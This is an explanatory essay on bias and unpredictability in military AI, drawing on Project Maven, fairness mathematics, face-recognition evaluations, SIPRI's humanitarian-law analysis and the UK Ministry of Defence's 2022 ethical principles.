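# Bias, unpredictability and the human-centricity principle in military AI

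## What are bias, unpredictability and human-centricity in military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a photograph, planning a supply route or ranking possible targets. Two of its recognised risks are bias and unpredictability. Bias is systematic error or skew in a system's outputs that disadvantages some people, groups or situations. Unpredictability is the degree to which developers and commanders cannot anticipate how a system will behave, or what effects it will have, in the conditions where it is used. The British Ministry of Defence addressed both risks in June 2022, when it published five ethical principles for its use of AI. The first, human-centricity, requires assessing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life.

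### Vehicle detection in drone footage

Both risks appear in the history of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) mention five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Maven's software labels possible targets and shows them in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

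Much of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project. The early training footage came largely from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that once the algorithms worked well enough in desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and they lost objects in snow. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the software. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, slowly began to recover. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's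 battlefields* (York, 2024) relays Bloomberg figures that fit this account: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or 30 per cent in snow.

The software was biased towards desert. It was also unpredictable in practice, because users could not tell from good results in one landscape how far performance would fall in another. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, accepted this. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) recounts that he pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought use in the field was the only way to improve them.

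A system can also fail without warning an operator who relies on its confidence rating. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force describes a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. Engineers call such software brittle because it works within a narrow set of assumptions and cannot adapt outside them.

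### Learning from examples, and two kinds of error

Developers of a program that recognises tanks use machine learning rather than writing a rule that defines a tank. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) describes machine learning as algorithms that find patterns in sample data and then apply them to new data. In the most common form, people first create training data by labelling thousands of images to show where each tank or truck is. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical settings step by step until its outputs closely match the labels. Engineers test the model on images held back from training. If those images come from the same desert as the training images, a high score is weak evidence that the model will work in snow.

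The labels themselves are a source of error. Maven's managers first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some became frustrated and wrote expletives on the imagery. The managers then used commercial labellers, with mixed success. Manson told The Wire China that the American agency overseeing part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

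A trained model typically gives each object in a new image a score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The software can produce a false positive, such as marking a farm lorry as a military vehicle or a civilian as a combatant, or a false negative, such as missing a tank. Lowering the threshold catches more tanks but also flags more lorries, and raising it does the reverse. People choose the threshold, and in doing so they decide which error matters more.

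When military vehicles are rare, most of a detection system's alerts can be false even if it classifies most vehicles correctly. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and the software detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones (5 per cent of 9,900). Only about 15 per cent of the alerts are right (90 ÷ 585), although the software classifies roughly 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

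Single accuracy figures therefore need careful interpretation. Bloomberg's 60 per cent is how often Maven correctly identified a tank. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) uses a different measure and reports that more than half of the early software's detections were wrong. He also reports that during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software and people miss different things, and for a long time Maven's team could not say which did better overall, partly because it had no measurement of human performance.

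Both risks are difficult mainly because a system can be accurate on average and still fail for particular people or in particular places. Suppose software is looking for civilians near a target, and 1,000 are present, 20 of them in wheelchairs. If it detects 970 of the 980 others and 5 of the 20 wheelchair users, its overall detection rate is 97.5 per cent, but it has missed about 1 per cent of the others and 75 per cent of the wheelchair users. The numbers are invented, but *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) raises the possibility that a system will fail to detect wheelchair users if its data contain few of them.

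Specialists disagree about whether the desert failure and the wheelchair failure should both be called bias. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish two usages. In the neutral usage, bias is any skew towards some characteristic or environment, as when a self-driving car trained on London data drives best in London. Such a skew may be useful. In the value-laden usage, bias is unfair treatment of groups of people, and so always bad. People who care mainly about reliability tend to use the neutral meaning, while those who care about discrimination tend to use the value-laden one. States have not agreed on either, but those that raise the issue mostly mean unfairness, and Blanchard and Bruun suggest building a shared definition on that concern. In war the two meanings overlap, because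 a skew towards one kind of terrain is unfair to civilians who live in terrain the data left out.

### Back office, decision support, autonomous weapons

The harm an error does depends on what the software is for. Back-office AI handles administration, such as personnel records or maintenance schedules. Its mistakes can damage a career or waste money, but they rarely kill anyone directly.

An AI-enabled decision-support system analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations. Targeting is the best-known use, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also studied how such tools could help to resupply army units with ammunition. In May 2021, British soldiers on a NATO exercise in Estonia tried out a machine-learning planning aid that processed data on terrain and surroundings. The UK Ministry of Defence says that this was the first use of AI on a British Army operation,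 and that the tool cut planning time with results at least as good as the human team's. Maven Smart System, which grew out of the original Maven project, is also a decision-support system. A user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. The platform now also includes large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on huge quantities of text. Analysts can discuss the detections with them in ordinary language.

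An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Bateman and Manson discuss two American projects of this type: Goalkeeper, a drone launched from the side of a ship, and Whiplash, an armed jet ski. Manson's reporting suggests the technology is immature, because automatic target recognition has not yet worked on these drones. The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It insists on "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

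According to Bruun and Bo, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ legally and practically in how their errors lead to harm. A misidentification by an autonomous weapon causes harm directly, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. This distinction is less firm in practice. One officer described to Manson how he rapidly approved Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace the human check adds little, and the software's errors go uncorrected much as they would in an autonomous weapon.

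### The rules of war that apply

International humanitarian law binds the parties to an armed conflict whether or not software contributed to a decision. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at military objectives and people who are lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rules on precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. British policy also names necessity and humanity as core principles. Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids suffering that is unnecessary for that purpose.

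The two kinds of machine error affect these rules differently. When software flags a civilian as a combatant and a commander attacks without proper checking, the attack may breach the rules on distinction and precautions. When software overlooks civilians near a target, the commander weighs the military advantage against too low an estimate of civilian harm, which distorts the proportionality judgement. These duties apply to each attack, so a low average error rate is not enough to meet them. Bruun and Bo argue that constant care requires attackers to consider the whole civilian population, including differences of age, sex, ethnicity and disability, so reducing bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice. They are more cautious about the ban on adverse distinction, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The ban clearly protects people in the hands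 of a party to the conflict, but lawyers dispute whether it governs targeting.

Another duty applies before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that changes is hard to review this way. Maven's suppliers retrained their algorithms overnight during the first phase of the war in Ukraine, and reviewing the desert version would have taught a reviewer little about the new one.

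### The British policy of June 2022

The principles appear in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied the UK Ministry of Defence's wider AI strategy. The Ministry wanted to speed up the adoption of AI as well as limit harm. The statement compares AI to electricity, a general technology whose dangers engineers deal with in design and use, and rejects early self-imposed limits as arbitrary and soon outdated.

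The Ministry lists six challenges. Algorithmic bias is the risk that skewed training data lead to discriminatory outcomes. Unpredictability is the risk that some systems behave unexpectedly, particularly in new or complex environments or as they continue to learn. Responsibility and accountability concerns a possible gap between systems that recommend or decide and the commanders who answer for them. The other three are unintended consequences and incentives, meaning side effects on human behaviour or on other systems; the implications for people whose work AI changes; and human control, meaning what human involvement a given use needs. In its entry on bias, the Ministry refers to harm to "certain groups of users", which is too narrow for a military document because it leaves out people who don't use the system, such as a civilian misidentified from the air. The principles are broader and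 cover both the people who operate a system and those it affects.

There are five:

- Human-centricity: assess and consider the effects of AI on people, positive and negative, across the system's whole life.
- Responsibility: establish clearly which humans answer for a system and how they exercise control over it.
- Understanding: make sure that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs well enough, and design the system to allow this.
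- Bias and harm mitigation: act in advance to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: demonstrate that a system is reliable, robust and secure.

The UK Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI apply to uses ranging from office administration to combat, and they do not change existing legal obligations. In November 2024 the Ministry turned them into detailed requirements in a directive, JSP 936.

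The Ministry wrote the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the trustworthy use of data and AI. They spent over 18 months consulting more than 100 experts. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) records that they sought out critics of defence, and that workshop participants from universities, industry and the military invented future uses of AI and discussed how a government should respond. The partners also tested the draft principles on hypothetical systems.

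An AI Ethics Advisory Panel provided limited further scrutiny. The Ministry appointed the panel's fifteen members, five of whom, including the chair, held posts in the Ministry or the British armed forces. The others included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel had met three times by the time the policy came out. Its role was only advisory, and it had no part in the Ministry's policies on AI safety or lethal autonomous weapons.

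## How does bias enter a military AI system, and what harm does it do?

Any system that helps to choose targets must treat some people and objects differently from others. A weapon designed to detect one model of enemy tank ignores lorries and ambulances, and the law of war requires such distinctions. This deliberate selectivity is bias only in the neutral sense of a skew, and need not involve statistical bias or unjust social bias.

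Statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction. A program that estimates the number of fighters in each of a hundred villages is statistically biased if nearly all its estimates are too high. If some are too high and others too low, so that the errors roughly cancel out, the program is inaccurate but not statistically biased. Unjust social bias is unfair treatment of a group. Either can occur without the other. A program that overestimates the number of civilians near every target is statistically biased, but its errors tend to protect people. A program that predicts which villagers soldiers will detain may be accurate and still unjust, if the soldiers have been detaining young men from one ethnic group for no good reason.

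In their full study, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (SIPRI, August 2025), Bruun and Bo use a test from human rights scholarship to distinguish lawful selectivity from injustice more precisely. Under this test, a distinction is arbitrary if it disadvantages someone compared with others in a relevantly similar situation, rests on an identifiable characteristic such as race, gender or age, and lacks an objective and reasonable justification. Attacking combatants but not civilians is not arbitrary, because the law puts them in different situations. Treating a 25-year-old man as a fighter because of his age and sex is much harder to justify.

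SIPRI limits its definition of bias to unintended unfairness. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will warns that someone could also deliberately program a weapon to attack people with certain markers of identity. Acheson cites as a precedent the American "signature strike", a drone attack on people whose observed behaviour fits a pattern, although the attacker knows little about who they are. Better training data and other remedies for accidental error would not fix a profile that a government chose deliberately.

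### Society, development and use

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias in military AI to three sources: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use.

Social inequalities affect which systems armed forces build, whom they use them against and what the training data contain. One of Blanchard and Bruun's examples is software that identifies protected buildings. If its developers treat Western architecture, such as the shape of a Western church, as typical of civilian buildings everywhere, the software may overlook places of worship that look different. Software that estimates how a weapon will injure people may likewise be based on the male body and misjudge the harm to everyone else.

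More complete data do not always help, because accurate data about an unequal world still reflect its inequality. Suppose two towns each contain ten insurgent cells. An army searches one town thoroughly and finds eight, but searches the other briefly and finds two. The army's records are accurate, but a model trained on them will rate the first town as four times as dangerous. If the army then sends more patrols to that town, it will find more cells there, and the new records will seem to confirm the model.

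Developers introduce further bias when they decide what to label, what the system should optimise and how to score its performance. Many of these decisions involve proxies, which are measurable substitutes for something harder to measure, as a postcode may be for income. A camera cannot show whether a person without a uniform belongs to an armed group, so a targeting program has to infer it from signs such as age, sex, dress, movement or phone use.

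Bruun and Bo discuss a system that treats the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is an enemy, although migrant workers may also use them heavily. Suppose that 80 per cent of fighters in a region use prepaid cards, compared with 10 per cent of settled civilians and 70 per cent of migrant workers. If there are few migrant workers, the sign looks useful on average, but the system wrongly marks them as enemies at seven times the rate of settled civilians.

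A system can also misread movement and behaviour. A group of young men with rifles may be preparing an ambush, or they may be hunting or celebrating. A system trained on too few examples of disabled people can mistake their behaviour for hostility. SIPRI mentions people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments, who might be classed as a threat because they shout or fail to respond. Deleting ethnicity or disability from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a learning algorithm can find the same pattern in the remaining variables.

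Bias in use arises after deployment. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-recognition tool trained on rural data that performs badly in a city. Maven's algorithms had a similar problem when they were moved from desert to snow. The population can also change while the system stays in one place. SIPRI cites research estimating that people with disabilities make up around 16 per cent of the population in peacetime and up to 30 per cent during conflict. Software trained on pre-war data would then be least reliable for this growing group.

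Users can also bias a system. If a model learns from the recommendations an analyst accepts, and the analyst readily accepts those that name members of one clan, the model will produce more recommendations of that kind. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to notice.

### Being flagged, and being overlooked

In targeting, these biases can lead a system to wrongly flag civilians or to overlook them, and the same training data can produce different errors for different groups. A system trained only on pictures of male fighters may miss female ones. SIPRI sets this aside as an operational rather than humanitarian problem, but the same pictures could also lead the system to raise false alarms mostly about civilian men.

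Failure to detect people is harder to notice, because it produces no alert for anyone to question. If an armed force estimates the number of civilians in a neighbourhood from phone activity, a poor neighbourhood with few phones will look emptier than it is. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same measurement can do harm outside targeting, because a relief agency that judges need from phone or social media use may send less help to communities without digital infrastructure. Biased surveillance can also harm people who are never attacked. Blanchard and Bruun describe how data from earlier conflicts may associate an ethnic or religious group with insurgency and lead an army to monitor that group more closely.

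### Rare combatants and false alarms

When combatants are rare, as military vehicles were in the drone example, most of a system's flags can be wrong. In a district of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants, a system that detects 95 per cent of the combatants would flag 950 of them. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the 99,000 civilians, it would raise 4,950 false alarms, and only about 16 per cent of its flags would be right (950 ÷ 5,900). At 10 per cent, it would raise 9,900 false alarms, and about 9 per cent of its flags would be right (950 ÷ 10,850).

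An average can hide differences in false alarms between groups, just as it can hide a failure to detect wheelchair users. If a minority makes up a tenth of the civilian population, and the system wrongly flags 10 per cent of its members and 5 per cent of all other civilians, the overall false-positive rate is only 5.5 per cent.

The result also depends on which group of people the system examines. If other intelligence first narrows the search to 2,000 people, half of them combatants, the same software with the 5 per cent error rate makes 950 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an individual flag unless the buyer also knows how common combatants are among the people the system will examine.

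### Why fairness measures conflict

There are several ways to define what makes a system equally good for every group. When the proportion of combatants differs between groups, a system that makes mistakes cannot satisfy all of these definitions at once.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that one such program, COMPAS, rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, and that the first followed from the second because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

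Her argument rests on a formula that links four quantities. In military terms, the base rate p is the proportion of combatants in a group. Precision (PPV) is the proportion of flags that are right. The miss rate (FNR) is the proportion of combatants the system overlooks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags. Then:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

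The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) combatants. For each correct flag, a system with precision PPV makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the number of civilians, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the term p ÷ (1 − p) can differ. It is 0.0101 for a base rate of 1 per cent and 0.0526 for a base rate of 5 per cent, so the false-positive rate must be about 5.2 times as high in the group with the higher base rate. The table shows this for two invented districts of 100,000 people each, with a system that detects 95 per cent of combatants in both.

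| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Combatants correctly flagged | 950 | 4,750 |
| **With equal false-positive rates (5%)** | | |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 4,750 |
| Flags that are right | 16% | 50% |
| **With equal precision (50%)** | | |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 950 | 4,750 |
| False-positive rate | 0.96% | 5% |

If the false-positive rates are equal, civilians in both districts are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag in District A is far less likely to be correct. If precision is equal instead, flags from both districts are equally reliable, but a civilian in District B is about five times as likely to be flagged. Raising the threshold in District A would not solve this, because the miss rates would then usually no longer match.

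Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. They set three conditions that must hold across groups: scores must match the actual proportion of combatants in every group, so that about 30 per cent of people with a score of 30 per cent are combatants; the average score of actual combatants must be the same in every group; and the average score of actual civilians must be the same in every group. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if every group has the same proportion of combatants. It can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those two situations. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with human analysts would not avoid the conflict.

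These results don't show that every inequality in error is unavoidable, because they concern differences in base rates, and an army often doesn't know the true ones. The army that searched one town more thoroughly than the other would conclude that their base rates differed when they were equal. It might then defend a higher false-positive rate in the first town as mathematically unavoidable, although its own search pattern had produced the difference. Mathematics also can't determine which measure matters most. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. For targeting, a commander needs both the false-positive rate in each group, which shows how much danger the system creates for civilians, and precision, which shows how much checking each flag needs.

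### Uneven error in image systems

The military examples in SIPRI's work are mostly hypothetical, and Blanchard and Bruun say the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI are relatively underexplored. The best measurements come from civilian systems, especially face recognition.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of the Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database. The researchers compared photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 reference images. With no minimum similarity score, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. Differences between groups appeared in searches for people who were not in it. With a minimum score of 0.8, the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of these searches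 for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for black women but 0.4 per cent for black men, so separate averages by race and by sex would have hidden the worst result.

At a threshold of 0.9, the program made no false matches for any group. But it found only 91.9 per cent of the people who were in the database, and the rate varied by group: 98 per cent for Asian people, 91 per cent for white people and 87 per cent for black people. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using an old version, and that the vendor says upgrades have significantly reduced the bias.

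A newer system did better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which used video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or sexes. At 50, the difference in false alerts was significant. Only three volunteers triggered a false alert at 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. That is too few to reveal a moderate difference, so the result is weak evidence of equal treatment. Surroundings mattered at least as much as demographics. The system recognised 93 per cent of the people on its watchlist on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84 per cent on another day in Oxford Street, a slightly wider range than between demographic groups.

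Better cameras would not remove all of these gaps. The US standards agency NIST, which continuously tests face-recognition algorithms, reports in *FRTE Demographics* that false matches occur mainly because some faces are anatomically similar. It finds them even in pristine images, at rates that differ by age, sex and race. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment with synthetic faces in which poorer images narrowed the gaps between groups in false matches but widened the gaps in misses. Most of the extra misses involved the faces of women and of black and Asian people.

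Systems that only detect a face or a body, without identifying anyone, are closer to what a drone needs, but the evidence of bias in them is less consistent. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a dataset for testing face detectors, reviews earlier studies in which detectors tended to do worse on darker-skinned people. One of those studies found that detectors did better on women, and another found that they did better on men. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars, cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults and darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones. It tests whether the miss rates of eight detectors vary with the position of the legs and elbows, the direction of the body and hidden joints, and whether any differences remain among pedestrians who appear the same size. Body position matters to armed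 forces because people under fire lie down, crouch and hide.

Few of these numbers apply directly to the battlefield. A police database search compares a face with stored portraits, whereas a drone operator may see a person from above as a few dozen pixels. A thermal camera records heat rather than visible skin colour, so findings about skin tone in ordinary photographs may not apply to it. Errors also harm different people. When a police search returns a wrong match, the person at risk is the one wrongly picked from the database, and officers can investigate before they act. A wrong flag in targeting can endanger the person in the picture and everyone nearby within minutes.

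Armed forces still need to test whether a system's error rates differ between groups, because a good average doesn't rule that out. Changing a threshold can remove a gap in false positives while opening one in misses, and a gap can be confined to people who share two characteristics. Armed forces have reason to expect these kinds of problem in their own systems, but they will have to measure the size of the gaps themselves.

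### SIPRI's legal analysis

No rule of international humanitarian law mentions bias by name, so SIPRI's 2025 study examines how biased errors affect existing duties. It draws on legal literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Its findings are therefore interpretations of the law rather than court rulings.

Under the principle of distinction, the main problem is the target profile, the set of characteristics that a system treats as signs of a lawful target. Some of the experts thought that broad profiles conflict with the duty to judge each person or object individually and in context. Others replied that the law gives armed forces wide discretion in drawing up profiles. SIPRI suggests that this discretion has a limit, and that an unreasonable criterion may be unlawful if it produces foreseeable and systematic errors.

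The profile matters more for some targets than for others. Workshop participants compared the use of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, against a weapons depot and against a temporary command centre. A weapons depot is military by nature, and its appearance may be enough to identify it. A temporary command centre is military only because of how people use it, so the system has to interpret human activity around the building and may mistake a local religious practice for enemy movement.

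Surrender is an especially hard case. The law forbids attacks on combatants who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender. In one hypothetical case, a loitering munition had learned to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several experts objected that people in some cultures surrender in other ways. Surrender is also rare, so a system would have few examples to learn from. The participants broadly agreed that armed forces could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if its designers had ignored culturally specific ways of surrendering. Some doubted that anyone should use autonomous weapons against people at all.

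Overlooking civilians matters most for proportionality, because it leads the commander to underestimate the harm. A decision-support system that misses part of the population may also recommend an unsuitable weapon. Neither error automatically makes the attack unlawful. The law does not require certainty. Legality depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee at the time, and therefore on whether the commander could or should have known that the system overlooked certain people.

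The duty to take precautions is the easiest of the three to breach through bias, because it covers planning as well as the attack itself, and a breach does not require intent; negligence may be enough. According to SIPRI, the duty arguably also covers a system's design, so relying only on data from Western media outlets could violate it. If an officer acts on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or verifying the target, SIPRI would classify this as a breach of precautions rather than of distinction.

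Testing a military AI system for bias has legal as well as technical effects, because it affects which errors an armed force can foresee. Once a force has measured a higher error rate for a particular group, it can hardly call the next such error unforeseeable. A force that refuses to test gains little legal protection if a careful force would have tested.

Lawyers dispute whether the ban on adverse distinction applies to targeting. SIPRI gives the example of a decision-support system that systematically overlooks minorities when it assesses civilian presence. If the ban applies, using such a system could breach it as well as the rule on proportionality. SIPRI says the duty of constant care arguably obliges states to prevent discriminatory effects whether or not the ban applies.

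### Remedies and what they cost

SIPRI considers it impossible to remove bias completely, and recommends measures to reduce it or limit the damage. The most obvious is to train the system on data that match the place where it will operate, including local minorities, dialects and family structures. This should reduce misidentification and failures to detect people. Smaller, local datasets may also make bias easier for users to spot.

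To represent a local population well, an army or its suppliers must collect more information about it, which means more surveillance and less privacy for the people whom the data should protect. Good representation is also hard to ensure in practice, because many military systems build on general-purpose models that private companies have trained without knowing where an army will use them. Companies may also refuse to disclose their training data. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to those data, but SIPRI could not establish how many states take that position. Where past surveillance has distorted the records, as in the two towns, more records of the same kind will repeat the distortion.

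Measuring error rates separately for each group addresses a different weakness, which is that an average across groups can mislead. SIPRI proposes using weapons reviews to test for discriminatory results across demographic groups. The main obstacle for an army is getting the data. The National Physical Laboratory was able to recruit hundreds of volunteers who stated their own ethnicity and agreed to walk past a camera repeatedly, but an army has no comparable way to recruit the residents of an enemy-held town. Testers also need to oversample small groups, such as wheelchair users, to measure their error rates reliably.

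British policing also shows that an organisation can measure bias and still fail to correct it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in the database software in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches producing possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The data regulator was not in a position to object, since a deputy commissioner said in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that her office had heard about the bias only the week before.

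The Home Office responded that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Even so, the people who wanted leads were able to overturn a correction that gave them fewer. A commander who needs targets quickly would face similar pressure, and the civilians harmed by the errors would have less chance to complain than suspects in Britain.

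Limits on use can reduce the harm from bias even if the software remains biased. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and restrict them to objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons depot. The system would then not have to interpret gestures, behaviour or the changing use of a building, the judgements most vulnerable to bias. Such limits would also rule out autonomous attacks on fighters without uniforms and on improvised headquarters in towns, so a force fighting insurgents would lose many of the uses it might want the weapons for.

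For decision-support systems, the corresponding limit is a requirement to check each recommendation against other sources before acting on it. Checking takes time, and armed forces buy these systems largely to save time. In the district with 1,000 combatants, a 5 per cent false-positive rate would mean officers had to verify 5,900 flags, of which 4,950 would be wrong. SIPRI also recommends training users to recognise bias and including cultural and gender advisers in development teams, but it leaves open whether users in fast-moving operations could handle the extra work of looking for bias.

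## Why can the behaviour of a military AI system not be fully predicted?

An armed force can plan around a bias it has measured. If tests show that a detector misses most wheelchair users, a commander can order extra checks for them. Other errors come without warning, and a system can surprise its users even when it does exactly what its designers asked. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), data problems, including bias, may lead to unpredictable outcomes and even violations of international law. Better data would remove only some of the unpredictability, because much of it comes from the enemy, the surroundings and interactions between systems.

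### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes three properties in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR. Technical predictability is how consistently a system matches its test performance on a task. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission. Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how the system works and why it acted as it did.

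Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may perform as well as it did in every test, which makes it technically predictable. But its operators don't know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot predict where it will turn or stop.

A weapon can also be easy to understand but hard to predict in operations. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the kind of radio signals that radar stations emit. A soldier can learn that rule in a minute, but can't tell from it which enemy crews will switch on their radars. A simple program connected to a faulty sensor is also easy to understand, but it will perform erratically.

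People can also predict a system's behaviour without understanding it. For example, a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable settings, might monitor one runway through one fixed camera. After a year, its operators may be able to predict reliably when it will raise an alert, although nobody can explain how it reaches its results. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not the process in between.

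The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates predictability from reliability in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Suppose two detectors are each wrong about 10 per cent of images, but one is wrong only when it snows and the other is wrong at moments nobody can identify beforehand. They are equally reliable, but the first is more predictable, so a commander can plan for its errors.

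In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability broadly, as the degree to which someone can say what an AI system will do. In their account, the predictability problem covers correct results as well as errors. Suppose a planning program is instructed to find the supply route least exposed to enemy fire, and it chooses a road past a crowded hospital. It has followed its instructions, but the staff who wrote them may not have foreseen the result. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that even a system with no design errors could produce unwanted results that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

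### Where the surprises come from

One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it encounters in use. Project Maven's trouble with snow was an example. A learning algorithm uses whatever features separate the examples in its training data, even irrelevant ones. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a vehicle whose camera software seems to recognise stop signs but may be responding to a certain shade of red. If so, the vehicle would pass every test in which stop signs were the only red objects, but it would also brake for a tarpaulin of that shade.

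Testing can make a military AI system's behaviour harder to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that developers train on images from many climates but test only in temperate Europe. If the developers keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests, it may do worse in the tropics, even though the training data included them. Performance can also drop because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant, so people cannot rely on common sense to predict where the software will fail.

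An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. If a vehicle stops for anything red, an enemy who learns this can halt a convoy with boards painted red. Soldiers have long used decoys and camouflage, but a decoy for a machine need not look convincing to a person. An enemy also looks for weak points and repeats whatever works, so a failure that occurred once in thousands of tests may occur every day in war. The Department of Defense adds that developers struggle to obtain large, realistic data samples for combat against a foreign enemy, which leaves them with little material for finding such flaws before an enemy does.

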